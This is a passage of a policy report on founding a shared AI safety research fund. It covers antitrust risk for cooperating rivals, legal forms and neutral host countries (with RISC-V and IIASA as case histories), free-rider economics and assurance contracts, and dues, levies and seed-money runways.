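By 4 December 2026, none of the three had announced a launch, and other institutions were taking up parts of SAFA's intended work. On 3 December, companies that had signed the White House Accord, including Meta and Nvidia, met officials and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will have to choose auditors before SAFA can certify any. California may certify auditors before SAFA does. Random Lengths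 News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a new state law that creates a registry of AI auditors, and November recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards.

### The charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez of Cohere published his "cartel" charge on 13 September, two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he supports it with two historical episodes. In 1975, he writes, the Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its rules, so it gave three firms a special status. It never published criteria for other firms to earn that status, and 25 years later there were still only three. The companies that issued the securities also paid for the ratings. The agencies went on to give top grades to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

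His other example is a European antitrust exemption from 1985. Car makers lobbied for it by arguing that modern cars were complex and safety-critical, so they needed control over who sold and serviced them. On this view, AI developers who ask for permission to cooperate are using safety in the same way.

The comparison with rating agencies is fair for SAFA's finances, since the companies under test would pay the tester, but weaker for its entry rules. Hassabis would give frontier status to any organisation whose model scored high enough, and a developer below the threshold would face no test. This protects outsiders only if the thresholds are public and someone other than the founders can challenge them. Gomez also has a commercial interest in the dispute, because Cohere competes with the larger laboratories to sell AI systems to banks and governments.

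Gomez wants the public and governments to find the solutions in consultation with industry, Karadeglia and Lord (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*. He also wants countries to coordinate, which a body of three American companies could not arrange by itself. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, made a related complaint about Amodei's call for a joint slowdown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes its description of a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". China's exclusion was partly deliberate, since Amodei had written that he wanted to widen America's lead over China.

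### What rivals may pay for together

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some such agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The legal risk of a shared AI body therefore depends on what its members agree to do.

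Jointly funding research carries relatively little antitrust risk. Suppose four developers each give $5 million to a fund that pays universities to study how models deceive their testers, and the universities publish everything. No developer has promised to charge more, build less or release later.

Sharing technical warnings is also fairly safe under antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce that law, said that well-designed exchanges of information about cyberattacks were unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats their statement as a useful model for AI. The statement covers technical details such as the signatures of known threats, but not commercial information such as prices, customers and strategic plans.

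A joint slowdown is much riskier, because a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains. Four subscribers to AI services made this claim on 18 September in their lawsuit against four of the companies that later signed the White House Accord. They argue that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. These allegations concern a slowdown, and a research fund would not raise the same issue unless its members used it to arrange one.

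| What rivals do together | Likely antitrust risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pay outside scientists for published research | Low | Each company stays free to build and sell what it likes |
| Share technical details of an attack or flaw | Low | No commercial information needs to change hands |
| Write a test that models must pass | Depends on the design | The test can protect the public or keep out a competitor |
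| Exchange prices, costs or release plans | High | Rivals can use the information to compete less |
| Agree to delay training or releases | High | It can count as restricting output |

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies could start work without one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had sought a broader antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" is the phrase of FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who suspects companies of using regulation and an exemption to keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination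 Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room to work together than the argument over a waiver suggests.

There is little written guidance, however. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* mentions that the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, recommended a 25% market-share threshold for joint research. A safe zone below that threshold would do little for the leading developers, who together probably hold more than a quarter of any market for frontier models.

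A founder who wants more certainty can use the Justice Department's business-review process, in which companies describe a plan in writing and the department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge it. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, has said that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting. A research fund with published grants would be easier to present to him than a slowdown.

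### What the law on joint research protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and later widened, gives rivals two protections when they do research together. Courts must judge their venture by the rule of reason and cannot condemn it automatically. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a plaintiff who wins a private antitrust lawsuit against them can recover only actual damages, plus interest and legal costs, instead of the usual triple damages.

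The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research findings. A fund that pays outside scientists would probably qualify, though the founders would want a lawyer to confirm it. The Act does not cover sharing prices, costs or marketing plans unless the research requires it. It also generally excludes agreements that restrict what members may research on their own. Four companies could therefore pay for a joint study of deception in AI models, but the Act would not protect a side agreement to stop their own work on more capable models.

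Since 2004 the Act has also limited damages for standards organisations, but not for the companies that take part in them. To qualify, an organisation must have open procedures and balance the interests of those affected. SAFA might struggle to meet that test if three companies wrote its standards while Meta and the open-source developers were outside. The founders therefore have a legal reason, as well as a political one, to let others in.

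### How an independent administrator helps

An independent administrator can keep a fund's members from learning too much about one another. Koivula and Tlaie propose that companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. If a company pays $10 million, any rival who sees the payment can calculate that the company spent $20 billion. An administrator could collect the figures in confidence and publish only the total.

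The same precaution applies to research plans. If companies meet to choose topics, each can learn what the others are working on and what they have given up. An administrator can instead ask each company separately for suggestions, let outside scientists choose among the proposals and withhold unpublished applications from all contributors. Company representatives would then have little reason to meet, and a lawyer could attend when they did.

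Companies cannot make an illegal agreement legal by working through an administrator. An administrator that told one company another's release date, or told all of them that their rivals were willing to wait, would be helping them to coordinate. Its contract should therefore forbid it to share such information, and its income should not depend on pleasing the largest contributor.

### Starting small or starting broad

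Founders often start with a small group because fewer parties have to agree. Three founders form three pairs who might disagree, six form 15 and twenty form 190. But the number of members only partly explains how long a launch takes. NIST asked for applicants to its consortium in November 2023 and launched it with more than 200 members about three months later, roughly as long as the Frontier Model Forum's founders took to announce the AI Safety Fund. NIST could move quickly because its members had no common budget to divide. SAFA, with only three companies behind it, had not launched almost five months after Hassabis published his essay.

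The harm done by starting with only a few companies also depends on what the body does. Companies left out of a standards body may later have to obey its standards, while those left out of a research fund can still read the papers it funds. A fund's founders can do more harm to researchers than to excluded companies, for example by defining safety research as the problems their own companies already work on. A fund could reduce this risk by having scientists from outside those companies write the definition before applications open.

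It seems better for a research fund to start small, provided that the founders limit their own advantage in the charter. Two or three developers and a foundation could start it with an outside administrator. The charter should say what a new contributor must pay, commit the fund to admitting anyone who meets the published terms, and set a date when any special rights of the founders end. The founders need to sign it before the first grant, since they will have less reason to give anything up once the fund is running.

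A broad group of founders makes more sense for a body that wants several governments to trust it. Hassabis hoped that an American standards body would lead to international standards, but a country that joined late would be accepting rules that Americans had written. A fund that began in California and later asked China or the European Union for money would face the same problem. Its founders would do better to bring in at least one partner from outside the United States before they choose where to register it.

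## Legal form and the choice of a neutral country

Founders must choose the fund's legal form and its seat, the country under whose law they register it. The form largely determines who can join, whether donors get a tax deduction and where leftover money goes if the fund closes. The seat determines which courts and regulators have power over the fund. Members remain bound by their own governments' rules even if the seat is neutral, though founders sometimes hope otherwise.

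### The forms a fund can take

The times in this table are rough, and founders usually spend longer negotiating with one another than on the paperwork.

| Form | Time to set up | Tax treatment of gifts | Who can be a member | What happens when it closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US charity, 501(c)(3) | Days to incorporate, often six months or more for tax exemption | Deductible for American donors, within limits | Anyone, or nobody if a board runs it alone | Assets go to another charity or to government |
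| US trade association, 501(c)(6) | Days to incorporate, months if it asks the tax authority to confirm its exemption | No charitable deduction, but companies can usually deduct dues as a business cost | Companies and people with a common business interest | Members can usually share the remaining assets |
| Swiss association | Days or weeks, plus months for tax exemption | Deductible for Swiss donors if the canton accepts that it serves the public | People and organisations from any country | Members vote to dissolve it, and a tax-exempt one passes its assets to a similar body |
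| Swiss foundation | Weeks or months | As for a Swiss association | Nobody, because a board runs it | A state supervisor dissolves it if its purpose becomes unattainable |
| Belgian international non-profit | A few months, because it needs a royal decree | Tax relief for Belgian donors only with separate approval | People and organisations from any country | Members or a court dissolve it, and assets go to a non-profit purpose |
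| Project under a fiscal host | Weeks | Same as for gifts to the host | Nobody in law, though advisers can guide it | The contract ends, and the money usually moves to another charity |
| Treaty organisation | Years | Depends on each donor's home country | States and sometimes intergovernmental bodies | Member states agree to end it |

An American charity is the obvious choice for a fund with mostly American donors, and the Partnership on AI is one. But a fund with only a few large donors may not qualify as a public charity for long. The usual test requires at least a third of a charity's support over five years to come from the public. Gifts from any one company or person count toward that third only up to 2% of total support, while grants from governments and publicly supported charities count in full.

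Suppose four companies each give $5 million a year for five years, $100 million in all. The test counts only $2 million from each, which adds up to 8% of the total. Even a looser version of the test requires 10%, so the fund would become a private foundation. It would then have to pay out about 5% of its assets a year, pay a small tax on investment income and follow stricter rules on dealings with its donors. The fund would pass if governments or public charities supplied slightly more than a quarter of the money, which gives founders a practical reason to involve them as well as companies.

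The trade association form, which the Frontier Model Forum uses, suits convening better than grant-making. Foundations can give to such an association, but they must make sure it spends their money on charitable work.

Founders can create a Swiss association by adopting written articles under article 60 and the following articles of the Swiss Civil Code, without government approval. The Roundtable on Sustainable Biomaterials (RSB), a multi-stakeholder body that sets standards, took this form. Its *Articles of Association* give it an independent legal personality and an unlimited life. Since 2023, associations that mainly collect or distribute charitable money abroad have had to enter the commercial register. This requirement would apply to most international research funds.

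The members of an association can later change its purpose, while a Swiss foundation's purpose is hard for anyone to change. A foundation therefore protects an endowment from impatient donors, but it also makes the founders' mistakes hard to correct. An association suits a fund that depends on regular payments, since contributors will want some say over whether it continues.

Neither Swiss form gives American donors a tax deduction for direct gifts. The common solution is a separate American charity that raises money and passes it on. A Belgian international non-profit has the same problem and takes longer to set up, but it might suit a fund that expects most of its money from European institutions.

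Using a fiscal host is the fastest way to set up a small fund, as the AI Safety Research Fund found. A treaty is the slowest way, and it excludes companies from membership. The treaty establishing one research institute in South Korea, as published by the Austrian Parliament, was open for signature only to states and intergovernmental organisations. A frontier developer could give such an institute money but could not become a party to its treaty.

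### What a seat settles

A host government can give up some of its powers over the fund in a host-state agreement, which sets out the fund's legal status and privileges. A text from the Austrian Parliament shows that Austria has such an agreement with the International Anti-Corruption Academy, a treaty organisation near Vienna. These agreements typically cover taxes, customs duties, residence permits for foreign staff and immunity from lawsuits.

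Some bodies without a founding treaty also receive privileges and immunities. Gavi, a pooled fund that buys vaccines for poorer countries, has them in Switzerland, where it is a foundation. Gavi is probably the best legal model for an AI safety fund that grows large enough to need such privileges.

Immunity matters less to a grant-maker than to a joint laboratory, which might want to protect model weights from search or seizure. Immunity may also prevent a researcher from suing when they believe the fund broke a contract, so a fund with immunity should offer independent arbitration.

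A neutral host country cannot exempt a consortium's members from the laws of their home countries. American sanctions apply to American citizens and companies wherever they are, and American export controls still apply to controlled technology after it leaves the United States. Telling a foreign colleague about such technology can count as an export even if both people are in the United States. China also controls exports of technology and data. Since 2017, it has required foreign non-profits funding work in mainland China to register an office there or work through a Chinese partner.

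American export controls generally do not cover published information, so a fund that pays for open papers has far fewer problems under them than one that circulates unreleased models. This exemption depends on what the fund does and would be the same whether the fund was based in Geneva or Delaware.

### RISC-V moves to Zurich

RISC-V is an instruction set, the vocabulary that software uses to control a processor, and anyone may use it for free. A standards body, RISC-V International, maintains it. The organization's registered purpose also allows it to finance research, according to onlineinfo.ch's *RISC-V International Association*, so its legal form would suit a grant-maker too.

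In 2019 its predecessor, the RISC-V Foundation, had more than 325 members, including the American chip designer Qualcomm and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei. That May the American government put Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Reuters' *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears* reported that several foreign members had raised concerns about American restrictions. The foundation was then incorporated in Delaware, and its chief executive, Calista Redmond, said foreign members would be "more comfortable" if it were incorporated outside the United States, according to Design & Reuse's *RISC-V Foundation moves to Switzerland* (2019).

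The new Swiss association's articles are dated 30 January 2020. The canton's commercial register, the Handelsregister des Kantons Zürich (2020), listed the association 36 days later at the address of a Zurich law firm. The decision took longer, since the foundation had first mentioned the move in December 2018. The Linux Foundation, an American organization, continued to handle much of the daily work, such as accounting and member management.

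RISC-V International's *History of RISC-V* says that there were no American export restrictions on RISC-V and that the move "does not circumvent any existing restrictions". The aim was to reduce uncertainty. Foreign members already had secure access to the specifications because they were public and openly licensed.

American law still applied to the American members, so the United States could order Qualcomm to stop cooperating with another member, even though Switzerland could protect the association from an order to expel that member. After the United States blacklisted Huawei, many companies were unsure whether they could discuss technical standards with it, and in June 2020 the Commerce Department issued a rule that allowed some of these exchanges. In 2023 several members of Congress urged the department to restrict American work on RISC-V with Chinese companies.

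RISC-V International's *Amended and Restated Internal Regulations* (2026) place the association under Swiss law but require members to obey the competition law of every jurisdiction they are subject to. A body can be neutral between countries without treating its members equally. In RISC-V International, a member that pays at least $250,000 a year appoints its own director. Universities, non-profits and individuals can join for free, but together they elect only two directors. The board can change the regulations by an 80% vote, without the members' consent.

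Members from the rival countries have stayed in contact. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* (2026) mentions summits in Europe, China and the United States. Nobody can know whether the Chinese members would have left a Delaware foundation, but basing the foundation in Switzerland cost little and removed one of their reasons to leave.

### An East–West institute near Vienna

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) is a harder test because its founders came from both sides of the Cold War. It is a research institute with its own scientists, so it is closer to a joint laboratory than to a fund. President Lyndon Johnson's administration first proposed it in 1966, and twelve organisations, most of them national academies or similar bodies, signed its charter in 1972.

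*Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) gives the fullest account of the negotiations. McDonald worked at the institute and relied mainly on American documents, so his coverage of the Soviet side is less complete.

Neutrality was only one argument for Austria. The Soviet negotiators liked Vienna for its neutrality, location and low costs, while the Americans preferred London or Paris and doubted that Vienna would attract leading Western scientists. France offered a site at Fontainebleau but withdrew it as the estimated cost of renovation rose. Austria offered a palace at Laxenburg, exemption from taxes and customs duties, and enough money to make its site cheaper than a French one.

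France would have needed a formal agreement between governments to grant the same exemption. The United States and West Germany refused to sign one because an East German organisation would be a founding member, and they did not then recognise East Germany as a state. Austria could grant the privileges without such an agreement. The non-governmental form therefore allowed scientists to join even though their governments would not sign an agreement together. A similar form might help an AI safety fund include researchers from both China and Taiwan.

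The founders used appointments, voting rules and dues to keep the institute balanced, rather than relying on Austria. The Soviet side chose the chairman of the governing council and the American side chose the director. Important decisions needed the support of enough founding members that neither bloc could act alone. The United States and the Soviet Union were each to pay $1 million, a third of the planned $3 million in dues, and the other ten founders were to pay $100,000 each.

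They also kept to subjects that governments would tolerate. The institute did no secret research and avoided military strategy. In 1974 its council even rejected a summer exercise on the Law of the Sea negotiations as too political. An AI safety fund would find it harder to keep to such subjects, because a method for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack is of obvious interest to militaries.

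Being based in Austria did not exempt IIASA from American export controls. In 1970 Soviet negotiators hinted that they might want the institute exempted from the American embargo on computer sales to the Soviet Union. The Americans ignored the hint, and the Soviets did not pursue it. In the 1980s IIASA rearranged its international computer connections, and the American government clarified which export and re-export rules applied to the institute's equipment. By 1989 IIASA was hosting two computer security experts from AT&T Bell Laboratories to reassure the American government.

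### When Washington stopped paying

The Reagan administration turned against the institute in 1981. In the National Science Foundation's *U.S. Withdrawal from IIASA* (1981), the agency's director told the secretary of state that the foundation would not pay for American membership after 1982, citing tight budgets and other priorities. The White House later gave political reasons as well, including alleged Soviet abuse of the institute and the repression in Poland. A British magazine had accused a Soviet official at IIASA of spying. He denied it and later resigned.

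The National Academy of Sciences, which held the American membership, withdrew at the end of 1982. Because no government was a member, another American organisation could take its place, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences did so on 1 January 1983. It raised $1.15 million that year, which by McDonald's figures was 57% of the dues it owed and left a gap of roughly $870,000. The Soviet member continued to pay its full 1982 amount of $1.92 million.

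Britain's Royal Society also left, citing the American withdrawal and the quality of the research, though it later retracted its criticism of the research. Another British body offered to replace it but could not find the money. Meadows, a critic of the American withdrawal, blamed Reagan for persuading Margaret Thatcher to end British participation. The Soviet leadership also decided to leave in 1982, and reversed the decision only after Jermen Gvishiani, the Soviet official who had negotiated the charter, organised a lobbying campaign.

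From 1984 the US government would consider paying for individual projects, but security reviews took more than a year, and the National Security Council rejected the first proposal. By 1987 the American member was paying about half its share, and most Eastern European members had cut their hard-currency payments in proportion. The governing council changed the schedule of dues to match.

Relations improved as the Cold War ended. The White House's *U.S. Participation in the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)* (1990) records the president's finding that the institute still did useful scientific work. Full government funding returned in 1992, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*. According to IIASA's *United States of America*, the United States remains a member, and its National Science Foundation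 supports the dues and now holds the membership.

IIASA survived mainly because it had many members, a replaceable national representative and a Soviet partner willing to wait. Austria, as host, helped with costs but could not make the United States pay. A new fund could copy the most useful of these arrangements by allowing, in its charter, a second organisation from the same country to replace a departing member.

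### Switzerland, Singapore or the United Nations?

The United States and China build most of the leading AI systems, so people who want a neutral host usually look to "middle powers", countries with less AI capability but useful money, industry or diplomatic standing. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals worth about $10 million, includes Switzerland and Singapore among its examples. It argues that such countries can act as independent evaluators and as neutral parties who check whether others keep an agreement. It also calls for "a wider range of democratic countries" to shape AI, an aim that China may not regard as neutral.

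Switzerland has the stronger legal framework. Its associations can admit members from any country, and it has long granted privileges to international bodies. The UN scheduled the first meeting of its new Global Dialogue on AI Governance for Geneva in July 2026, and the Swiss government already helps to organise the annual AI for Good summit there. Hosting these meetings does not commit Switzerland to pay for safety research or house a fund. Swiss neutrality also has limits. The country adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia in 2022, and a fund based there would have to obey them.

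Singapore has done more to bring American and Chinese researchers together on AI safety. In 2025 it hosted the meeting that produced the Singapore Consensus, a shared list of research priorities from scientists in the United States, China and elsewhere. A fund based in any country could use that list to write its first call for proposals. Singapore is less attractive to donors, because its main tax deduction for donations is for gifts to charities that serve the community in Singapore. It could still be a good place for the fund's scientific meetings or an Asian office.

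A UN-centred body would give more countries a voice. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argue for one in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The report's contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, but no American frontier developer. The report describes the UN's new scientific panel, which assesses evidence, and China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China suggested basing that organisation in Shanghai, which would make it hard to present as neutral between China and the United States.

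The UN's legitimacy comes from its member states, so companies could not join a UN body as equals. American support is also doubtful. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. A UN body could publish research priorities or advise a separate fund, but a fund that needed a UN vote to start might wait years.

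### Could American and Chinese members both join?

A Swiss association could legally admit both American and Chinese members, as RISC-V International does. Their work together would depend on which members were involved and on the research. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, contributed to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report but has been on the American Entity List since March 2025. The list restricts the supply of American technology but not gifts of money. A fund could therefore probably pay the academy's researchers for a published paper, after checking for sanctions, but it could not send them controlled American chips without a licence.

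In the least risky version, universities and scientific academies would be the members, and governments and companies would contribute money without joining. The fund would pay only for research that will be published, and would leave access to unreleased models to separate agreements between developers and researchers. This would exclude work that needs the newest models, but the fund could still pay for plenty of other research, including methods for checking whether a developer has kept a promise.

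Political pressure could end even this limited cooperation, since either government could tell its institutions to leave. Under IIASA's original formula, the fund would immediately lose a third of its income. Switzerland looks like the best of the three seats, but a fund there would also need a lower cap on each country's share, or a reserve large enough to pay its existing grants.

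## Seed grants, membership dues and levies

A shared fund needs regular income, but each company would rather its rivals paid. The following example illustrates this with invented figures.

### Free riding in numbers

Suppose five AI companies can all use the same safety research, and each gains $0.40 from every dollar that anyone spends on it. The gain might come from avoiding an accident or not having to repeat an experiment. Each dollar returns $2 to the group but only $0.40 to the company that spends it. No company will fund the research alone, because it would lose $0.60 of every dollar.

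Now let each company choose between giving $10 million and giving nothing:

| Companies that give | Research budget | Net result for each giver | Gain for each company that gives nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10m | –$6m | $4m |
| 2 | $20m | –$2m | $8m |
| 3 | $30m | $2m | $12m |
| 4 | $40m | $6m | $16m |
| 5 | $50m | $10m | – |

If all five companies give $10 million, each gets $20 million of benefit, a net gain of $10 million. If only four give, the fifth gains $16 million without paying, $6 million more than if it had paid. This advantage is the same however many others pay, because a company that keeps its $10 million loses only $4 million of benefit. If all five reason this way, there is no fund and no company benefits.

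### Contracts that need enough signatures

An assurance contract can remove the reason to hold out if it requires the right number of signatures. Suppose the contract binds only if all five companies sign. A company that refuses then stops the whole fund and gains nothing, while one that signs nets $10 million if the others sign too. Signing is also safe, since nobody pays if anyone refuses.

A contract that needs only four signatures does not have this effect. Once four companies have signed, the fifth would net $10 million by joining and $16 million by staying out, so it stays out. Every company would like to be the fifth and may delay in the hope that four others sign first. The contract might still succeed, because once three have signed, a fourth would net $6 million by joining and nothing by refusing. But it may wait to see whether the remaining company signs instead.

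Requiring all five companies to sign gives each one a veto. A company that dislikes the charter, or has no interest in the research, can prevent the other four from starting. Founders could instead name a smaller group and require every company in it to sign. Three named companies would each net $2 million, and any that refused to sign would lose that gain. The two outsiders would gain $12 million each without contributing, but the research would get done. A group of two would not work, because each would lose $2 million.

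In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a further inducement: if the contract fails, the organiser pays a small sum to everyone who signed. A company that expects the contract to fail therefore still has a reason to sign. A foundation could offer such a payment to help start a fund, and would pay nothing if the contract succeeded.

These results assume that all five companies gain equally and know how much they gain, and that each extra dollar of research is as useful as the last. They also assume that the companies care only about money, decide once and keep their promises. In reality, a company with most of the market might gain more than a dollar from each dollar it spends, and would then pay alone. A company might also pay to improve its reputation or to discourage regulation. Nobody can measure the $0.40, so a reluctant company can always claim that the research is worth less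 to it.

The assumption that companies decide only once whether to pay matters most for a fund that needs money every year. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a free rider by stopping their own payments, and fear of this may keep everyone paying. But it also means that one company's departure can lead to others. An assurance contract that covers only the first payment doesn't secure later ones, so the contract should cover several years.

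### Seed grants

Seed funding is the easiest money to arrange because founders negotiate the amount once, and a foundation can pay all of it while companies are still arguing about dues. It is also the least steady income, since it is meant to run out, and it gives its funders the most influence because they usually write the charter.

Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, is a large recent example. Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) reports that the members promised $500 million over five years and chose Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors as fiscal host for a pooled fund. The coalition's grants are for democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security, so technical safety research is at most a small part of its work. The pledge averages $100 million a year and has a known end date that grantees can plan for.

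Founders can also use seed money to let members start with low dues. Natcast, the non-profit set up to run America's National Semiconductor Technology Center and organise joint chip research, planned to do this. Its *NSTC Membership Fees* (2024) gave members a discount of 66% in 2025, 33% in 2026 and none in 2027. A university with over $150 million in federal research spending would have paid $16,500, then $33,000, then $50,000. The plan depended on a single public donor, the federal government, and in August 2025 the Commerce Department moved to take back the billions of dollars that the previous administration had committed to Natcast.

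### Flat and tiered dues

Membership dues are regular payments in return for a place in the body. With flat dues, every member pays the same amount, which is a good reason for giving them equal votes. Five companies could cover a $10 million budget by paying $2 million each. But the fund will lose its poorest member if the dues are more than that member can afford. If one of the five can afford only $200,000, flat dues that keep all five raise just $1 million.

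Most consortia therefore charge dues in tiers. MLCommons, a consortium of more than 125 members that builds AI benchmarks, lists its fees in *Get Involved*. A company with at least 500 employees pays $90,000 a year plus a $90,000 joining fee. One with 10 to 499 employees pays $18,000 a year plus $18,000 to join. Academics can join for free and vote.

Other bodies set dues by different criteria. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, adjusts dues for a member's revenue, type and home country. The Object Management Group, a software standards body, bases them on revenue and voting rights, according to its *Membership Fees*. DMTF, which sets standards for managing computer systems, lists three prices for companies in its *Membership Dues*. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, combines a charity that is free to join with a trade association that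 charges dues. The Medical Technology Enterprise Consortium, whose members compete for US military contracts for medical research, comes closest to a flat rate, according to its *Annual Membership Dues*.

| Body | High annual rate | Low annual rate | What the rate depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | $90,000 | Free for academics | Staff numbers and type of member |
| OMG, full voting members | $75,000 | $11,000 | Revenue |
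| AI Alliance | $75,000 in the trade association | Free in the charity | Which body and tier a member joins |
| W3C (2024 examples) | €59,500 for a large French company | $1,905 for a small Indian company | Revenue, type and country |
| DMTF | $32,000 | $8,000 | Tier |
| MTEC | $5,000 | $500 for groups of organisations | Size and type of member |

These bodies spend their dues mainly on staff, meetings and shared technical work, and none relies on dues to pay for a research programme. Members supply much of the labour, and the AI Alliance's charity asks for time, talent and other resources instead of cash. At MLCommons' top rate, a research fund would need about 111 large companies to raise $10 million a year. There are far fewer frontier developers than that, so the fund would have to charge each of them perhaps twenty times as much.

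Higher membership tiers also buy more influence. A company with $500 million in revenue can pay OMG $75,000 to vote in both of its main technical committees, or $37,500 to vote in only one. The AI Alliance gives members of its invitation-only $75,000 tier a seat on a steering committee. MLCommons charges large non-profits and government bodies the same $90,000 as large companies but gives them no vote. That rule would be a poor fit for a fund that wants governments and charities to balance industry.

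Dues set by revenue band can still take a smaller share of revenue from larger companies. An OMG member with $10 million in revenue pays $21,500 for full voting rights, or 0.215% of its revenue. A member with $500 million pays 0.015%, and one with $50 billion pays 0.00015%, because the top band has no upper limit. A research fund using similar bands would get relatively little from the companies that could afford the most.

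Dues are steadier than gifts because members budget for them and organisations rarely change the rates. DMTF's restructuring for 2019 was its first in more than ten years. MLCommons' large members once paid $75,000, according to MLCommons' *Join Our Community*, and it announced a rise for June 2025, so the $90,000 figure may also be out of date. But members can usually leave at the end of a year, and new dues can take years to introduce. The Industrial Ontologies Foundry (IOF), which develops shared vocabularies for manufacturing data, included dues in a budget in late 2019. Its board postponed them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and they took effect in October 2023.

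### Levies on revenue or spending

A levy replaces the bands with a formula, so large companies pay in proportion to their size. Nobody has to negotiate each company's payment, but the companies still have to agree on the rate and what it applies to. The formula proposed for an AI Assessment Fund is 0.05% of capital spending, which is hard to divide between AI development and other uses. Revenue is easier to check, especially for publicly traded companies.

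Income from a levy also rises and falls with the industry's revenue. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, up 1,300%, which implies about $1.16 billion a year earlier. A levy of 0.05% on revenue would have raised about $0.6 million from Anthropic in the first half of 2025 and $8.15 million in the first half of 2026. A fund that hired staff and promised grants based on the 2026 amount would struggle to pay for them if revenue fell. It could charge the levy on average revenue over three years, but it would then raise less at first.

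Members of 1% for the Planet, an environmental association, accept a voluntary levy of 1% of their annual sales, which goes to environmental causes. The association's *Membership dues and pricing* says that dues count towards this 1%. Members choose which groups to support, so the levy does not create a pooled fund. A similar levy for AI developers might let each one spend part of its contribution on outside research of its choice and pay the rest into a pool. That would make joining more attractive but weaken the pool's independence.

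Only a government can make companies outside the consortium pay. Britain did this for gambling in April 2025, when a compulsory levy replaced voluntary donations. Gambling companies now pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of the money they keep after paying out winnings, and a fifth of the proceeds goes to research. A similar law for AI developers would end most free riding among them in the country that passed it. Companies could also no longer threaten to withdraw their money by leaving the consortium, though they could still lobby the government to lower the rate.

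### Contributions from states

Governments can also use a formula. CERN's members, for example, pay in proportion to the size of their economies. They accept equal votes partly because no member is much larger than the others. Germany, the biggest contributor, pays about a fifth of the total.

Under the same formula, which divides costs in proportion to gross domestic product, the United States would pay roughly four-fifths of the cost of a fund shared with Britain, Canada and Switzerland. Congress would probably want the United States to have more than one vote in four in return, and an American withdrawal would end the fund. The United Nations limits its largest contributor's share of the regular budget to 22%. A fund with a similar limit would need smaller states to pay more than their proportional share, or companies and foundations to make up the difference. Governments could also match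 industry's money, as the American government does at the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution.

State contributions tend to be steadier when a treaty requires them. Otherwise they depend on annual budgets, and a government can quickly withdraw its support, as the United States did with IIASA.

### How long does $30 million last?

These kinds of income arrive at different times, so a new fund can run out of money even if its plans for dues eventually succeed. For example, suppose a fund starts with $30 million of seed money and spends $10 million a year, including grants. It collects $1 million in dues in its first year, and dues rise by $1.5 million each year after that. The table leaves out interest and inflation, which would have opposite effects.

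| Year | Dues | Costs not covered by dues | Seed money left | Seed money left if a large member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1m | $9m | $21m | $21m |
| 2 | $2.5m | $7.5m | $13.5m | $13.5m |
| 3 | $4m | $6m | $7.5m | $7.5m |
| 4 | $5.5m | $4.5m | $3m | $1.35m |
| 5 | $7m | $3m | $0 | Runs out early in the year |
| 6 | $8.5m | $1.5m | $1.5m short | – |
| 7 | $10m | $0 | – | – |

The seed money runs out at the end of year five, and dues do not cover costs until year seven. The fund needs only another $1.5 million to get through year six, so a seed grant of $31.5 million would have been enough. The founders could also save that $1.5 million by cutting costs by $300,000 in each of the first five years.

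The last column assumes that a member paying 30% of the dues leaves at the start of year four and nobody replaces it. Dues that year fall from $5.5 million to $3.85 million, and the fund ends the year with $1.35 million in reserve. In year five it collects $4.9 million instead of $7 million, leaving a shortfall of $5.1 million. The reserve runs out after about three months.

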